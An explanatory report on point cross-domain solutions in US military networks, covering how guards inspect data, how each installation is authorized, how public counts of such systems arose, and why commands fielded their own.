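# The Proliferation of Point Cross-Domain Solutions on US Military Networks

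## What is a cross-domain solution, and when is it a point solution?

The United States military separates its computer networks by the classification of the information they carry. NIPRNet (the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) carries unclassified traffic, and SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries Secret traffic. JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries Top Secret material, including "sensitive compartmented information," which is intelligence open only to people who hold a specific approval in addition to a Top Secret clearance. A cross-domain solution (CDS) is a controlled interface that lets people or machines on one of these networks access information on another, or move information between them.

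A designated provider runs some CDSs as an enterprise service for many organizations. An organization may also buy, install and manage its own CDS inside its network. Official texts call this a point-to-point CDS; "point solution" is a shorter name. Over the years, military programs and commands fielded many point solutions, each with its own settings and approval to operate.

A security domain is a network or system under one security policy and one maximum classification level, and two domains can have the same maximum. *Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum* (Koelsch, 2013), an Army colonel's research paper at the Army War College, lists five Secret-level networks that forces in Afghanistan used, including SIPRNet, a British network and a State Department network. Each had different authorized users, so information moving between them still needed a controlled crossing.

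### Why the networks are separate, and why data crosses anyway

Separation protects against disclosure, such as someone without clearance reading a Secret plan. It also protects against attack, because hostile software that enters through an unclassified network has no way to reach a classified one. Any crossing puts both protections at risk. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, a primer from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which has developed this equipment for more than thirty years, therefore says a CDS has to prevent both spills of classified data and attacks on classified networks.

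In principle, a single computer system could hold information at every classification level and show each user only what that user's clearance allows. Koelsch traces defense planners' efforts to build one back to the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, whose governing council was working towards such a system in 1971 while developing interim measures. Four decades later, he considered moving information between domains still a major obstacle to command.

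Planning a military operation requires combining data from separate networks. By Koelsch's account, logistics data sits on NIPRNet, data for command and for the use of force sits on SIPRNet, and much of what a commander knows about the battlefield originates on JWICS. Staff need to see this data together because people cannot reliably merge that much information by looking from one screen to the next. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) is likewise based on the premise that combat operations and software development both require data to move between domains.

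Where no CDS exists, people carry the data by hand. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes staff burning CDs on one network and walking them to another. Koelsch writes that commanders in many cases break the rules when the approved route is too slow or does not exist. He gives no figures, and his paper argues for more cross-domain capability, so the claim is only an experienced officer's testimony.

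### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the military's long-haul network and sets out how organizations connect to it. The 2023 version of its *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* divides CDSs into access, transfer and multilevel types.

An access CDS lets one person use several domains from one machine without passing data between them. AFRL's SecureView, for example, runs separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on a single desktop, each at its own classification and connected to its own network.

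A transfer CDS moves data between domains and enforces a security policy on the movement. The simplest kind is a diode, which permits traffic in one direction only. A guard inspects each item against a configured set of checks, called the rule set, and then passes, alters or blocks the item. AFRL's ISSE Guard, for example, can handle traffic in both directions.

A multilevel CDS stores data of different classifications together, with a label on every piece, and answers a user's query with only the pieces that the user's domain and credentials permit. AFRL treats this as a special case of transfer, whereas DISA lists it as a separate type.

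Koelsch illustrates all of these arrangements with a generic tracking system. System A, on an unclassified network, receives and stores reports of events and displays them as a "common operational picture", a shared map that staff use to follow what is happening and where. The organization then installs a second copy, System B, on SIPRNet for Secret events. A user who wants both pictures now has two workstations.

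Koelsch's System C, an access solution on the higher network, shows both pictures on one screen, so users no longer need a separate screen for each network. The pictures remain separate, though, because neither copy holds the other's data. To merge them, the organization adds a guard that passes unclassified events up to System B, where a new component converts the guard's output into the structure of System B's database. Users on SIPRNet then see unclassified and Secret events on one map. NIPRNet users gain nothing from this version, so in the more common design both copies have a converting component, and each group of users sees events up to the classification level of its own network.

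The multilevel alternative replaces the two copies with one system, which labels all events and shows each user a different selection. In Koelsch's example, a British officer might see events marked for release to Britain or to NATO as well as US Secret ones, while a French officer would see only the NATO events. He reports that a few such systems work, but they need expensive secure infrastructure and a great deal of labour to prepare every data feed. He considers them too expensive for staffs who only occasionally need to look across domains, so the usual arrangement remains a guard between two copies.

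A guard of this kind depends heavily on the systems it connects. They have to share data standards, deliver data in formats the guard accepts, and keep their databases synchronized. Koelsch argues that the less compatible the two systems are, the more work the CDS has to do.

### One message through a guard

Suppose the Secret copy of the tracking system holds a supply convoy's position, and logistics staff on NIPRNet need it. That position report has to move from the "high side", the more highly classified network, to the "low side".

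The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires the owner of the information to specify, before any data moves, the classification at each end, the direction of the flow, the structure of the data, any filtering, the transfer protocol and the throughput. Engineers can then configure the guard for exactly that traffic.

The guard receives the report on its high-side connection. Inside the guard, cryptography and mandatory access control (operating-system rules that ordinary users and programs cannot override) keep the two networks isolated, so the report cannot bypass the inspection.

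The next step is to check the message's format. A position report, for example, should have certain fields in a certain order, a plausible latitude in the latitude field, and nothing extra at the end. A machine can check such rigid messages well. Documents and free text are harder to check because nobody can list in advance everything a paragraph might contain. AFRL advertises filters for both structured and unstructured data in ISSE Guard.

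The guard then inspects the content. It checks data moving to the low side mainly for information that side is not allowed to receive, such as a Secret marking or a mention of an intelligence source in the remarks field. It checks data moving to the high side mainly for attacks, such as malicious code embedded in an image.

If the rule set calls for it, the guard alters the report, for example by deleting the remarks field, and lets the rest through. Some flows also require what the Department of Defense calls reliable human review, in which a person who knows the subject reads an item moving from high to low and confirms that it meets the security policy. A report that fails any of these checks is not transferred.

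A report that passes goes onto NIPRNet, where the receiving system converts it into its own format, as in Koelsch's example. The guard also writes an audit record that staff can later use to reconstruct what crossed. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor's page, lists logging and auditing, layered filtering, and a trusted operating system among the features that distinguish a CDS from a firewall.

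Guards perform these steps in much the same order, but the checks depend on how each guard is configured. Two guards of the same make will pass and block different items if different people wrote their rule sets.

### Who owns it and who runs it

DISA distinguishes point solutions from enterprise services by who owns and manages them. A point-to-point CDS is "purchased, implemented, and managed within the authorization boundary of the organization's own network". The authorization boundary encloses all the equipment and software for which one official accepts the risk. An enterprise CDS is approved for use by an enterprise cross-domain service provider, which maintains the infrastructure and its security and offers the cross-domain connection to other organizations.

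The same model of guard can be a point solution in a command's own server room or part of an enterprise service in a provider's data center, where many commands send traffic through it. The Department of Defense also recognizes an intermediate case, the "enterprise-hosted" CDS, which is a point-to-point CDS that a provider manages and that other users may be able to join with little or no modification. Commercial cloud companies provide a newer form of shared service. The U.S. Army made its Enterprise Cloud Management Agency the only supplier of these cloud-based cross-domain services to Army units outside the intelligence networks, unless the Army's chief information officer grants a waiver.

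The second part of DISA's definition limits point solutions to organizations that cannot use an enterprise provider. This reflects when the department wants point solutions to exist, and its policy has put enterprise services first since at least 2015. The limit is less reliable as a description, because DISA's own procedure allows for a customer who declines an enterprise service even though the provider has stated that it can meet the need. Who owns and manages a solution is therefore the safer test of whether it is a point solution.

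Point solutions also differ greatly in how much they put at risk. DISA's "point-to-point" category includes tactical equipment in combat vehicles, aircraft and ships, which may have no dependable link to a distant data center. It also includes "minimal community impact" cases, such as a device that brings satellite positioning or time signals into a classified network, a one-way tap that copies traffic into a closed system for security analysis, or a CDS between networks isolated from everything else. A guard that releases documents from SIPRNet to NIPRNet can fall into the same category, although the consequences of a mistake are far more serious.

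### Product, installation and flow

People may use "guard" to mean a product, one installation of it, or the traffic it carries. ISSE Guard is a product that many organizations can field. The ISSE Guard in a particular command's server room is an installation, with its own rule set and its own position between two particular networks. An installation can consist of several devices, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *cross domain solution* allows. The convoy reports that travel down through the installation are a data flow, and the same installation may carry other flows, such as weather data going up.

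Approval works differently for the product and for the installation. The government assesses a product once, before organizations field copies of it. According to the National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office of that name (NCDSMO) maintains the security requirements for CDSs and oversees their testing. Military organizations must normally choose from a baseline list of products available for deployment, which the Department of Defense placed under NCDSMO's predecessor in its 2015 policy. A modified product or a new technology is considered only when nothing on the list can do the job.

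Each installation of a CDS needs its own authorization, the formal decision that it may operate (older texts say "accreditation"), even if the product is on the baseline list. An official responsible for the local system accepts the risk to the organization, and a department-level body then rules on the risk to everyone else who shares the connected networks. Laboratory tests of the product cannot determine this second risk because it depends on the site. DISA's risk analysis therefore considers the data involved and the type of partner at the other end of the connection. DISA offers a "repeatable" authorization to owners who field many copies of a CDS, but they must still track each copy's location, deployment dates and an identifier such as a serial number.

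A recent case shows that the two approvals are separate. Amazon Web Services offers a cross-domain product, and in June 2025 Mohseni reported that DISA had obtained approval to use it within Citadel, an environment for software development teams. The authorization covered that use of the product, so another organization that wanted its own copy would have to seek separate authorization.

How a CDS is authorized also depends on the networks it connects. Connections at Secret and below go through the Defense Department's connection approval process, according to the U.S. Army (2024) policy on authorizing CDSs. DISA also applies that process to Top Secret networks that carry no compartmented information. A CDS that connects to a Top Secret compartmented network such as JWICS instead follows the policy of the Director of National Intelligence, but its owner must still register it with DISA if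 it also connects to SIPRNet.

Department policy requires officials to weigh the operational need for each data flow against its risk, whoever runs the equipment. When an enterprise provider can meet an organization's request, DISA closes the request for a separate CDS and the flow runs through the provider's system, but the original request number stays attached to that organization's requirement. Moving a flow to an enterprise service therefore removes or prevents a separate installation without ending the flow.

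An official who gives a number of "cross-domain solutions" could be counting products, installations, or flows. If forty commands each install the same guard and each send three flows through it, there is one product, with 40 installations and 120 flows.

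## How many cross-domain solutions did the US military have?

The trade press has repeatedly put the number of cross-domain solutions at more than 800. That figure comes from a list of possible products that a new joint office reviewed in 2006–07 for both the military and the intelligence agencies. It does not count installations. Published figures for installed equipment cover only two guards, the Navy's Radiant Mercury and the Air Force's ISSE Guard. A limited search of public sources found no total for the Department of Defense in any year.

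### The inventory of 2006–07

On 10 July 2006 John Grimes, the Defense Department's chief information officer, and Dale Meyerrose, his counterpart under the Director of National Intelligence, founded the Unified Cross Domain Management Office (UCDMO) as a single office to deal with duplication among separately built cross-domain solutions. Its first task was to cut the list of those in operation to 24. Grimes and Meyerrose judged that 24 would meet the needs of the defense and intelligence communities without significant redundancy.

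The office began with a staff of five, so its leaders asked the agencies' chief information officers to lend people. They also set up a "tiger team", a temporary group of experts assigned to one task. The team soon found that it needed a common vocabulary to compare equipment from different agencies. In January 2007, the office released an agreed set of terms, in which "cross-domain mechanism" covered both manual and automatic methods.

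The team started with a list of more than 800 items that it believed to be cross-domain products. Over three months, it applied a fairly simple set of criteria and accepted 15, nine fewer than Grimes and Meyerrose had allowed.

In March 2007 the news site Route Fifty's *CDMO will make you a believer* reported a talk by Edward Bryant, the office's chief technical director, on how the selection worked. His staff asked program managers what their systems could do that the products already chosen could not, and left a system off the list if it added no useful function. Bryant said he had yet to meet a program manager who could explain in detail what information a system needed to transfer and why. Such managers could help the office list products, but they could hardly have given it a reliable count of data flows.

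The office sorted the rejected items into categories, including research, development, legacy devices and cross-domain tools, and left them for later review. The starting list therefore mixed working equipment with projects still in the laboratory.

The 15 accepted products became the first baseline list. Version 2.1, which the office released in July 2007, has 17 entries: nine transfer products, six access products and two multilevel products. Two products, DTW and MDDS, are listed under both transfer and access, so the list contains 15 distinct products. Radiant Mercury and ISSE Guard have one entry each.

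### How the 800 became "approved" systems

In 2007, Route Fifty described the office as winnowing "some 800 systems", which could mean products or installed devices. The introduction to *Web extra*, GCN's August 2008 interview with the office's director, Marianne Bailey, was more specific but less accurate. It described the 800 as "approved" cross-domain entities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had reduced to about two dozen over the previous five years. The office was then only two years old, and its review had taken three months.

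*Cross-domain office aims for secure data sharing* (Defense One, July 2011) also used the word "approved" and credited the UCDMO with cutting the number of solutions from more than 800 to about a dozen. The UCDMO declined to take part in the article, so it did not confirm the claim.

Bryan Topscher, who managed a competing guard at Boeing, told Defense One that agencies and departments had each kept their own lists of approved solutions before the UCDMO existed. Many of the 800 items may have come from those lists, and a product that several agencies had approved could have appeared more than once. But the items that the UCDMO classed as research or development would not normally have had approval to operate. GCN also pointed out that the term "cross-domain solution" can include procedures for carrying disks from one network to another, so some entries on the starting list may not have been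 equipment.

The 800 was even further from being a count of authorized installations. In the GCN interview, more than a year after her office had produced its baseline list, Bailey said the office had begun "deep dives" to capture all the cross-domain systems operating in the intelligence community. It did not yet have a complete inventory of working systems, at least on the intelligence side.

The size of individual fleets also suggests that the 800 were not installations. Lockheed Martin (2009) announced a Navy contract that covered field support for 483 of its Radiant Mercury guards worldwide, all of which share a single entry on the baseline list. If the 800 had been installations, this one guard would have accounted for more than half of them, leaving about 300 for every other transfer, access and multilevel product in the military and the intelligence agencies.

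The cut from 800 items to 15 removed no equipment from any network, because the baseline list governs what an organization may choose when it next needs a CDS. A guard already in use keeps running until its owner replaces it or an official withdraws its authorization. The office handled replacement separately, compiling a separate list of products that would have to be removed in the following few years.

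Suppose that thirty commands run an older guard and the office leaves it off the baseline. This shortens the list by one product, but all thirty guards still pass data. If the commands later replace them with ISSE Guard, the government has one fewer product to test and support but still has thirty installations. The office offered baseline products for use either as point solutions or within enterprise services, so a command could comply fully with the list and still install its own guard.

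The list itself also did not shrink steadily. Route Fifty expected about 14 products in March 2007, the July version had 15, and later press reports gave about two dozen in 2008 and about a dozen in 2011. The office could add a product if it filled a capability gap, significantly extended an existing capability or cost less. The product also had to pass certification testing with no findings of concern and have at least three years of support remaining. The 2008 figure could therefore reflect additions to the list, or GCN may have been repeating the original target of 24.

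### The Radiant Mercury fleet

Radiant Mercury is a Navy guard that also serves the Army, the Air Force, intelligence agencies and allied forces. Lockheed Martin has developed it since 1992. Site counts come from three U.S. Navy papers that support the President's annual budget request, each titled *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010, 2012 and 2015).

| Date | Sites | Systems | Source |
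|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | not given | 483 | Lockheed Martin |
| February 2010 | over 340 | not given | U.S. Navy |
| February 2012 | over 420 | 660 | U.S. Navy |
| February 2015 | over 420 | not given | U.S. Navy |

The 2012 exhibit lists over 420 sites "and 660 fielded", which presumably means 660 systems. If so, there were about 1.6 systems per site, and a count of sites would understate the number of systems by more than a third.

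The number of systems grew by 37 percent between 2009 and 2012. During the same period, the office was telling program managers to move to baseline products, which included Radiant Mercury. Some of the new systems may have replaced guards that were not on the list, so the total number of guards could have stayed level or fallen. The Navy's figures cover only one product, so they can't show whether this happened. They do show that the number of systems can grow even when the product list is short.

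The system counts are probably more reliable than the site counts. The program charges its customers an annual fee for each Radiant Mercury system in operation, so its managers have a reason to know how many there are. The site counts appear among the program's performance measures, in a sentence about the capability it is supposed to provide. The Navy used almost the same sentence in 2012 and 2015, both times giving "over 420" sites. The number of sites may have been stable, or staff may have copied the text from one year's budget to the next.

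All of these figures also include users outside the US military. The exhibits refer to coalition and allied forces as well as American commanders, and do not give separate figures for them. They also do not distinguish guards that a single organization runs for itself from guards in an enterprise provider's data center.

The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) shows no funding in this budget line from fiscal year 2018 on. Customers' fees pay for much of the program, so the lack of funding does not mean that the Navy was withdrawing the guard, but it does make later budgets less likely to continue the series.

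### The ISSE fleet

The most detailed public figures for any guard are those for ISSE Guard in *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016). At its peak, in an unspecified year, ISSE Guard was in use at 160 operational locations. An inventory in September 2015 found 73 systems carrying 734 "threads", apparently the paper's word for separate data flows.

They describe this as 46 percent fewer systems, but 73 is 46 percent of 160, so the reduction is 54 percent. They seem to have confused the share that remained with the share that was removed. Alternatively, they may have compared the 73 systems with an earlier total that they do not report. But a 46 percent fall to 73 would imply about 135 systems at the start, which is too few for even one at each of 160 locations.

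The comparison is also weak because it compares a number of locations with a number of systems. Some locations may have had several systems, as Radiant Mercury sites evidently did. If so, the peak number of systems would have been higher than 160, and the reduction greater than 54 percent.

Fewer systems could carry so many flows because ISSE itself had changed. When it was first accredited, in 1995, each installation handled one method of transfer, such as email or a folder where users left files. Version 3.4 let several organizations share an installation between two domains, and version 3.6.1 extended this to more than two. Organizations could then merge their guards, and one organization went from 18 systems to three. By September 2015, the average ISSE system carried ten flows.

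Gwin and Barrett also claim that the smaller fleet supported the flow of "298 percent more data". They report no earlier figure, and the number of flows does not measure the volume of data, since one flow may carry a few short messages a day and another a continuous stream of images. If they meant that the number of flows rose 298 percent to 734, the earlier total was about 184. That would be slightly more than one flow for each of the 160 locations, about what one would expect if most of the fleet were early, single-method installations.

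On this reading, ISSE installations fell by more than half while flows roughly quadrupled. An official could therefore truthfully report either a large reduction in cross-domain systems or a large increase in cross-domain connections. Gwin and Barrett consider the thread count the more realistic estimate of what the guard delivers.

### Why a department-wide total is hard to find, and hard to define

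The government should have the records to produce a total, because every installation needs its own authorization. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon official's briefing, includes annual re-accreditation among the steps after deployment. Officials who review installations every year must have some list of them.

Even so, a total taken from those records would depend on which record the officials counted. One of DISA's repeatable authorizations can cover many copies of a CDS, so there may be fewer authorizations than devices. Counting DISA's request numbers could instead overstate the total, because a request number remains after its flow moves to an enterprise provider. The count could therefore include organizations that no longer have their own guard, or never had one.

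Officials also disagree about what counts as a point solution. DISA includes tactical equipment among its point-to-point solutions. Adam defines a point-to-point CDS as a local installation in a non-tactical environment, and puts tactical equipment, from satellites to devices that soldiers wear, in a separate category. A program that fitted a small CDS to each of 500 vehicles would add 500 point solutions under DISA's definition and none under Adam's.

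Adam also reports in his briefing that access solutions have the most units deployed, but he gives no total. The published counts for Radiant Mercury and ISSE Guard don't include access solutions, because both are transfer products.

The search found no department-wide total, including for the years 2018 to 2026, after the National Security Agency's NCDSMO had taken over the UCDMO's role. It also found no source for a figure of "over a thousand." The search did not cover reports by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) or the Defense Department's inspector general, or DISA's budget documents, any of which could contain a count.

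A total of over a thousand is still plausible if it includes every type of CDS. The Navy reported 660 Radiant Mercury systems, which are transfer units, in 2012. If access units already outnumbered transfer units that year, as Adam reports they did in 2024, the two types together came to over 1,300. This estimate includes the allied and intelligence systems in the Navy's figure. At least half of the total would also be access equipment, much of it possibly individual desktops, so the total would not be a count of the separately managed guards moving data between military networks.

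## Why did each program and command field its own?

Until 2006, a program that needed to move data between networks usually had a budget for its own mission, data in its own formats, and its own officials to approve the result. No central office could tell it what other programs had already built, so fielding a separate guard was often the most direct solution. Many programs also discovered the need only after engineers had designed the system for one network. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from advocates of reform, who give no figures for how much each cause contributed.

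### Guards for one mission and one kind of data

ISSE Guard began as a tool for a single command. In 1988 the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, released the USAFE Guard, named after United States Air Forces in Europe. The guard's sole purpose was to distribute "threat update messages", according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity. It received its certification and the name ISSE in 1995.

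Engineers had a technical reason to build guards this narrowly. NSA's *Global Information Grid Information Assurance Capability/Technology Roadmap* (2004), a draft plan for securing the military's networks, explains that engineers design each CDS for a specific purpose and specific data. Changing how people use it or how the data is encoded will usually defeat its security. Testers also lacked the resources to examine every possible configuration, so NSA wanted strict control over any change. A program with a new kind of data therefore could not simply send it through another program's guard.

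The products in use in 2004 divided up the work by type of data:

| Data | Main products | What could cross |
|---|---|---|
| Email | DII Guard | Plain-text messages, with a few types of attachment in some cases |
| Fixed-format messages | Command and Control Guard, Radiant Mercury | Messages that matched set field lengths, characters and number ranges |
| Files | ISSE Guard, Trusted Gateway Solution | Mostly plain text and images, with human review before release to a lower network |

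A headquarters that needed all three could therefore have three guards between the same two networks, each performing a different function. Some needs had no accredited product. NSA listed live chat and Microsoft Office document transfer as technologies still under consideration for development. Office files were a particular problem because they can contain hidden information and small programs called macros.

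A general multilevel computer would have removed much of the need for separate guards. NSA reports that such machines cost many millions of dollars to develop, for a market of a few thousand units at best. They also ran few of the commercial programs that staff used every day. According to NSA, the military had no multilevel system it could deploy on a large scale, so arrangements that keep each security level on its own network became more common. NSA lists the proliferation of guards among the drawbacks of those arrangements.

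### From first user to wider use

ISSE's developers added functions as new users asked for them. Later versions handle more than 140 file types, including Office documents, and optional software copies databases between networks. During the 2014 exercise Unified Vision, ISSE carried 12 channels of video to participants in Norway and Germany. Its name also changed, from "Imagery Support Server Environment", which NSA used in 2004, to "Information Support Server Environment", which CSIAC uses.

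The Navy funded Radiant Mercury's development from its own budget, and Lockheed Martin has worked on it since 1992. The system specialized in formatted messages, which it could "sanitize" by removing or altering whatever the recipient was not allowed to see. A limited search found no account of its first installation.

Other organizations then found uses for Radiant Mercury. NSSA's *Radiant BREEZE*, a page from a military space plan that uses information from 1997–98, describes a proposal to broadcast a common picture of the battlefield to allies. The planners intended to sanitize the data with already accredited software, such as Radiant Mercury.

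According to an internal NSA newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, one of the agency's divisions received 1.2 million records a day on the movements of large ships, far more than analysts could sanitize by hand. The division adopted Radiant Mercury, which sanitized the records and forwarded them to users such as the Navy and Coast Guard in near real time. By the time Shephard Media published *US Navy awards Radiant Mercury support contract*, the guard could connect to most major military command and intelligence systems.

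Organizations that reused a product did not necessarily share an installation, so each new user of a successful guard could add another point solution.

Another Navy system, OED (Ocean Surveillance Information System Evolutionary Development), which is a multilevel system rather than a guard, spread less easily. The Navy first installed it in intelligence centers on shore, then adapted it for two command ships, the USS *Mount Whitney* in 2001 and the USS *Blue Ridge* in 2003. Koelsch credits it with saving space, power and cooling aboard ship and with meeting many of the fleet's documented cross-domain needs.

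NSA also praised OED's record but doubted that it could serve the whole military. OED required customized versions of command software and had to operate inside a secure facility where everyone held a Top Secret clearance. An intelligence center already had such a facility, but many other potential users did not and still needed a different solution.

### The exchange that designers left out

Koelsch traces many cross-domain problems to the way programs document new systems. A joint military system must pass an interoperability certification, which is meant to show that it can exchange information effectively. Koelsch found that the governing instruction, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not require a program to declare exchanges between copies of its own system on different networks.

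His tracking system, with one copy on NIPRNet and another on SIPRNet, shows how this could happen. The program declares what each copy exchanges with other systems but omits what the two copies need to exchange with each other. Engineers work from those declarations, so they do not design a data flow between the copies or choose data formats that an approved guard can inspect. The system passes certification and works on both networks, but the two copies cannot communicate.

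Koelsch expects program managers to put off this problem until after the system is fielded, or to rely on some outside service to solve it. Someone then has to find a suitable guard and adapt the finished system to it. Koelsch describes converting existing data to a common structure as costly. The resulting guard is likely to be configured for one system's peculiarities and hard for other programs to share.

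Some systems avoided this because they were designed from the start to cross between networks. The Automated Message Handling System, for example, delivers official messages to recipients in several security domains. Koelsch also describes a planning system whose many subsystems use a common message format and shared message processors. He considers this more efficient than giving every subsystem its own CDS, provided each program formally records its dependencies.

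The Army Battle Command System went years without a way to transfer data to other security domains. By 1999 its components could exchange many kinds of data, but they all operated at US Secret. That was enough for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a one-way feed supplied the locations of units outside the system. A new version in 2004 improved the data standards but added no cross-domain transfer. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan soon wanted to exchange much more information with coalition partners, and in 2013 Koelsch wrote that those needs were still unmet.

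This example supports Koelsch's claim that programs left cross-domain needs until late, but it does not show that the Army later added a guard. He also gives no count of programs that added one late. The instruction he cites dates from 2012, long after the Air Force and Navy built their first guards. His argument can explain older point solutions only if earlier editions of the instruction had the same gap, or if programs habitually overlooked cross-domain exchanges.

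There is some evidence that they did. Bryant said in 2007 that some program managers could not explain what their systems needed to transfer. Route Fifty also reported his comment that "we tend to overbuild" because developers could not tell whether a feature would solve the problem. A manager who cannot specify the data has little basis for judging whether an existing guard would work. However, Bryant was promoting his office's review at a trade show, and he was giving an impression rather than survey results.

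### No central office and several sets of rules

Even a manager who knew exactly what was needed had trouble finding out what already existed. Bailey, the UCDMO's director, described organizations that had developed cross-domain equipment internally for their own applications. Customers who wanted to share information had nowhere to go for help, she wrote, and often developed another isolated solution.

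The same lack of coordination affected research. After the UCDMO was founded, its staff listed 31 capabilities that users needed, such as email exchange, video conferencing and the detection of hidden content, and compared the list with the research programs they knew of. As late as 2008, most of those programs were pursuing the same five or six requirements. Nobody had been tracking the work centrally, so a customer could not easily find out that another organization was already developing something similar.

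Customers could look for products on the baseline list, but not all of them did. In *Approved tools to share secured information remain underutilized*, Hammersla complained that agencies were still spending millions of dollars on home-grown systems despite the approved products available. He thought many federal managers did not know such products existed. Hammersla was chief operating officer of Trusted Computer Solutions, a company in this market, so he had a commercial reason to favor finished products over agencies' own projects.

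Different security rules also made it harder to reuse another organization's guard. In 2007 Route Fifty reported that the Defense Department certified systems under its own program, the intelligence agencies followed a directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, and civilian agencies used NIST standards. Within the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had each added requirements to the basic process.

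Bailey wrote that the defense and intelligence communities had their own officials to accredit systems. One official did not have to accept another's approval, so a program that reused a proven guard could still have to repeat much of the testing and save less time than expected. The UCDMO's draft procedure was meant to end duplicate tests and let organizations share their evidence, which implies that they had been repeating work.

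Bailey acknowledged that separate rules may have made sense before the networks became so interconnected. The attempt to remove the division only partly succeeded. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix, 2020) describes one approval process for ordinary classified systems and another, with different documents, for systems that handle compartmented intelligence or belong to special access programs.

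The Pentagon had tried to coordinate cross-domain work before 2006. According to Bryant, an earlier working group achieved some cooperation between agencies but failed because it lacked high-level authority. He did not say when it met or who belonged to it. DISA set up a working group on multilevel security in 1997, but it is unclear whether Bryant meant that one.

His explanation fits program managers' incentives. A working group can recommend that a program use another organization's guard, but the program's manager still answers to superiors who want the mission to succeed. Bryant's office did not set policy either, and drew its authority from Grimes and Meyerrose, who had approved its plans. Bryant said that program managers had begun to admit, "We didn't know you were serious," and to submit their systems for review.

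### The approval queue

According to Bailey, these separate efforts sent so many components through the Defense Department's certification process that customers waited one to two years for approval to operate. Security practices were less consistent among the intelligence agencies.

Customers who waited two years still did not get the information sharing they needed. Bailey blamed a lack of adequate equipment and common standards. The delay may also have contributed, since a mission can change substantially in two years while a guard's approved configuration stays the same.

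Bailey does not say how many requests were in the queue, whether one to two years was an average, or how much of that time requests spent waiting rather than being tested. Her account supports the claim that uncoordinated requests slowed approval, but it is not detailed enough to estimate how much faster a coordinated process would have been.

The waits may have led to more point solutions, although Bailey does not make this claim. A manager who expects to wait two years has a reason to apply early, before the requirement is clear. The manager may also prefer a guard that the program controls to one that depends on another organization's place in the queue. Both choices would add requests and lengthen the wait for everyone else.

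Long waits could also have had the opposite effect and kept the number of installed guards down, by persuading some organizations to do without one. NSA reported in 2004 that people moved information between networks by retyping it, carrying it on disks and swapping hard drives. The available evidence does not show which response was more common.

### The case for building locally

For much of this period, organizations had no shared service to use instead of building their own guards. The European air command received its guard in 1988, 18 years before the UCDMO existed. In 2008, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were still setting up their enterprise services. In 2013, Koelsch described a full network of shared cross-domain services as a goal for 2015 to 2020.

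Commanders could not suspend operations until then. NSA wrote of an "urgent need" for cross-domain solutions as US and allied forces came to rely on fast networks to coordinate. Koelsch observed that commands, services and agencies were all working towards seamless multilevel systems, but their solutions "never arrive in time to meet near-term requirements". A local guard, even a limited one, could therefore be a sensible choice.

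The approved products also did not meet every need. In March 2007 Bryant acknowledged that no product on the new baseline list could handle streaming data. The list would not have helped a unit that needed live video from an aircraft.

The list's deadlines could also be hard to meet. The December 2009 version, which Hammersla reproduced, contained 15 products. The UCDMO planned to stop new deployments of five of them, including the listed versions of ISSE and Radiant Mercury, on 1 October 2010. A program that selected one of these five in December had ten months to deploy it. If approval still took at least a year, the program would have missed the deadline, although it might have been able to switch to a newer version.

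Urgency is a good explanation for why a command built something when no suitable product existed, but a weaker one for why research programs were all pursuing the same few capabilities. Better information could have prevented some of that duplication without delaying anyone. A decision could also be reasonable for the command that made it and still impose risks on others. Bailey wrote that organizations had made many connections based on mission need alone, with too little thought for protecting the networks they shared.

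## What does each separate installation cost to approve and maintain?

An organization that installs its own guard must complete a four-phase approval process, undergo a yearly review, and maintain specialized equipment for as long as the guard runs. A search found no audited figure for what this costs. The closest available figure is Koelsch's unsourced estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The official procedures are better evidence because they set out the work an owner must repeat for every installation. One organization that replaced 18 ISSE systems with three also reported where it saved money, but not how much.

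### Who has to agree

Under DISA's 2023 procedures, an owner must submit a request through a Cross Domain Support Element, an office that manages cross-domain work for a military service or defense agency. The approval boards accept agenda requests only from these offices.

The Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board examines the risk each CDS poses to shared networks and makes a recommendation. The DSAWG, a Defense Department working group, then reviews the risk and decides most cases. It passes cases beyond its authority to the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee.

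The technical board and the DSAWG each meet once a month, and the support element generally has to submit a request 14 days before the technical board's meeting. If a request misses that deadline by a day, its owner must wait for the following month's meeting, about six weeks away. A point solution may go through this cycle two or three times before it can operate. Officials can vote electronically on an uncontroversial request, which avoids some of the waiting.

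### Phase 1: stating the requirement

The owner and the support element first work out what information has to move and why. The support element may conclude that the mission does not need a crossing, or that another method would do. If a crossing is needed, they compare the available solutions. The Department of Defense expects this comparison to consider whether there is money and staff to support the equipment for its whole life.

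The support element then opens a request in a database on SIPRNet and uploads the documents. One is a memorandum confirming the need. Its signer must be a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equivalent rank, with authority to release funds. Another is the first part of the Cross Domain Appendix, which the owner extends in each of the next two phases.

An owner who wants a separate transfer guard for a non-tactical setting must also complete a questionnaire. The support element sends it to the enterprise providers, who each say whether they could carry the traffic. Some owners also need an exemption from a 2018 suspension of new point solutions.

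People outside the owner's control can delay this phase, because the request cannot go forward until the providers have replied and the right officials have signed. If the proposed installation does not meet the department's criteria, the owner must also write a plan to correct the shortfall.

Once the DSAWG approves the requirement for a point solution, its secretariat assigns a three-part ticket number, such as 1234-0001-001. The first part identifies the configuration, the second the individual copy, and the third the revision. Three identical guards at three locations would share the first part and differ in the second.

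### Phase 2: engineering and risk rating

The owner and the support element now design the installation. They complete the second part of the appendix, write a plan and procedures for testing the guard on site, and draft a risk assessment.

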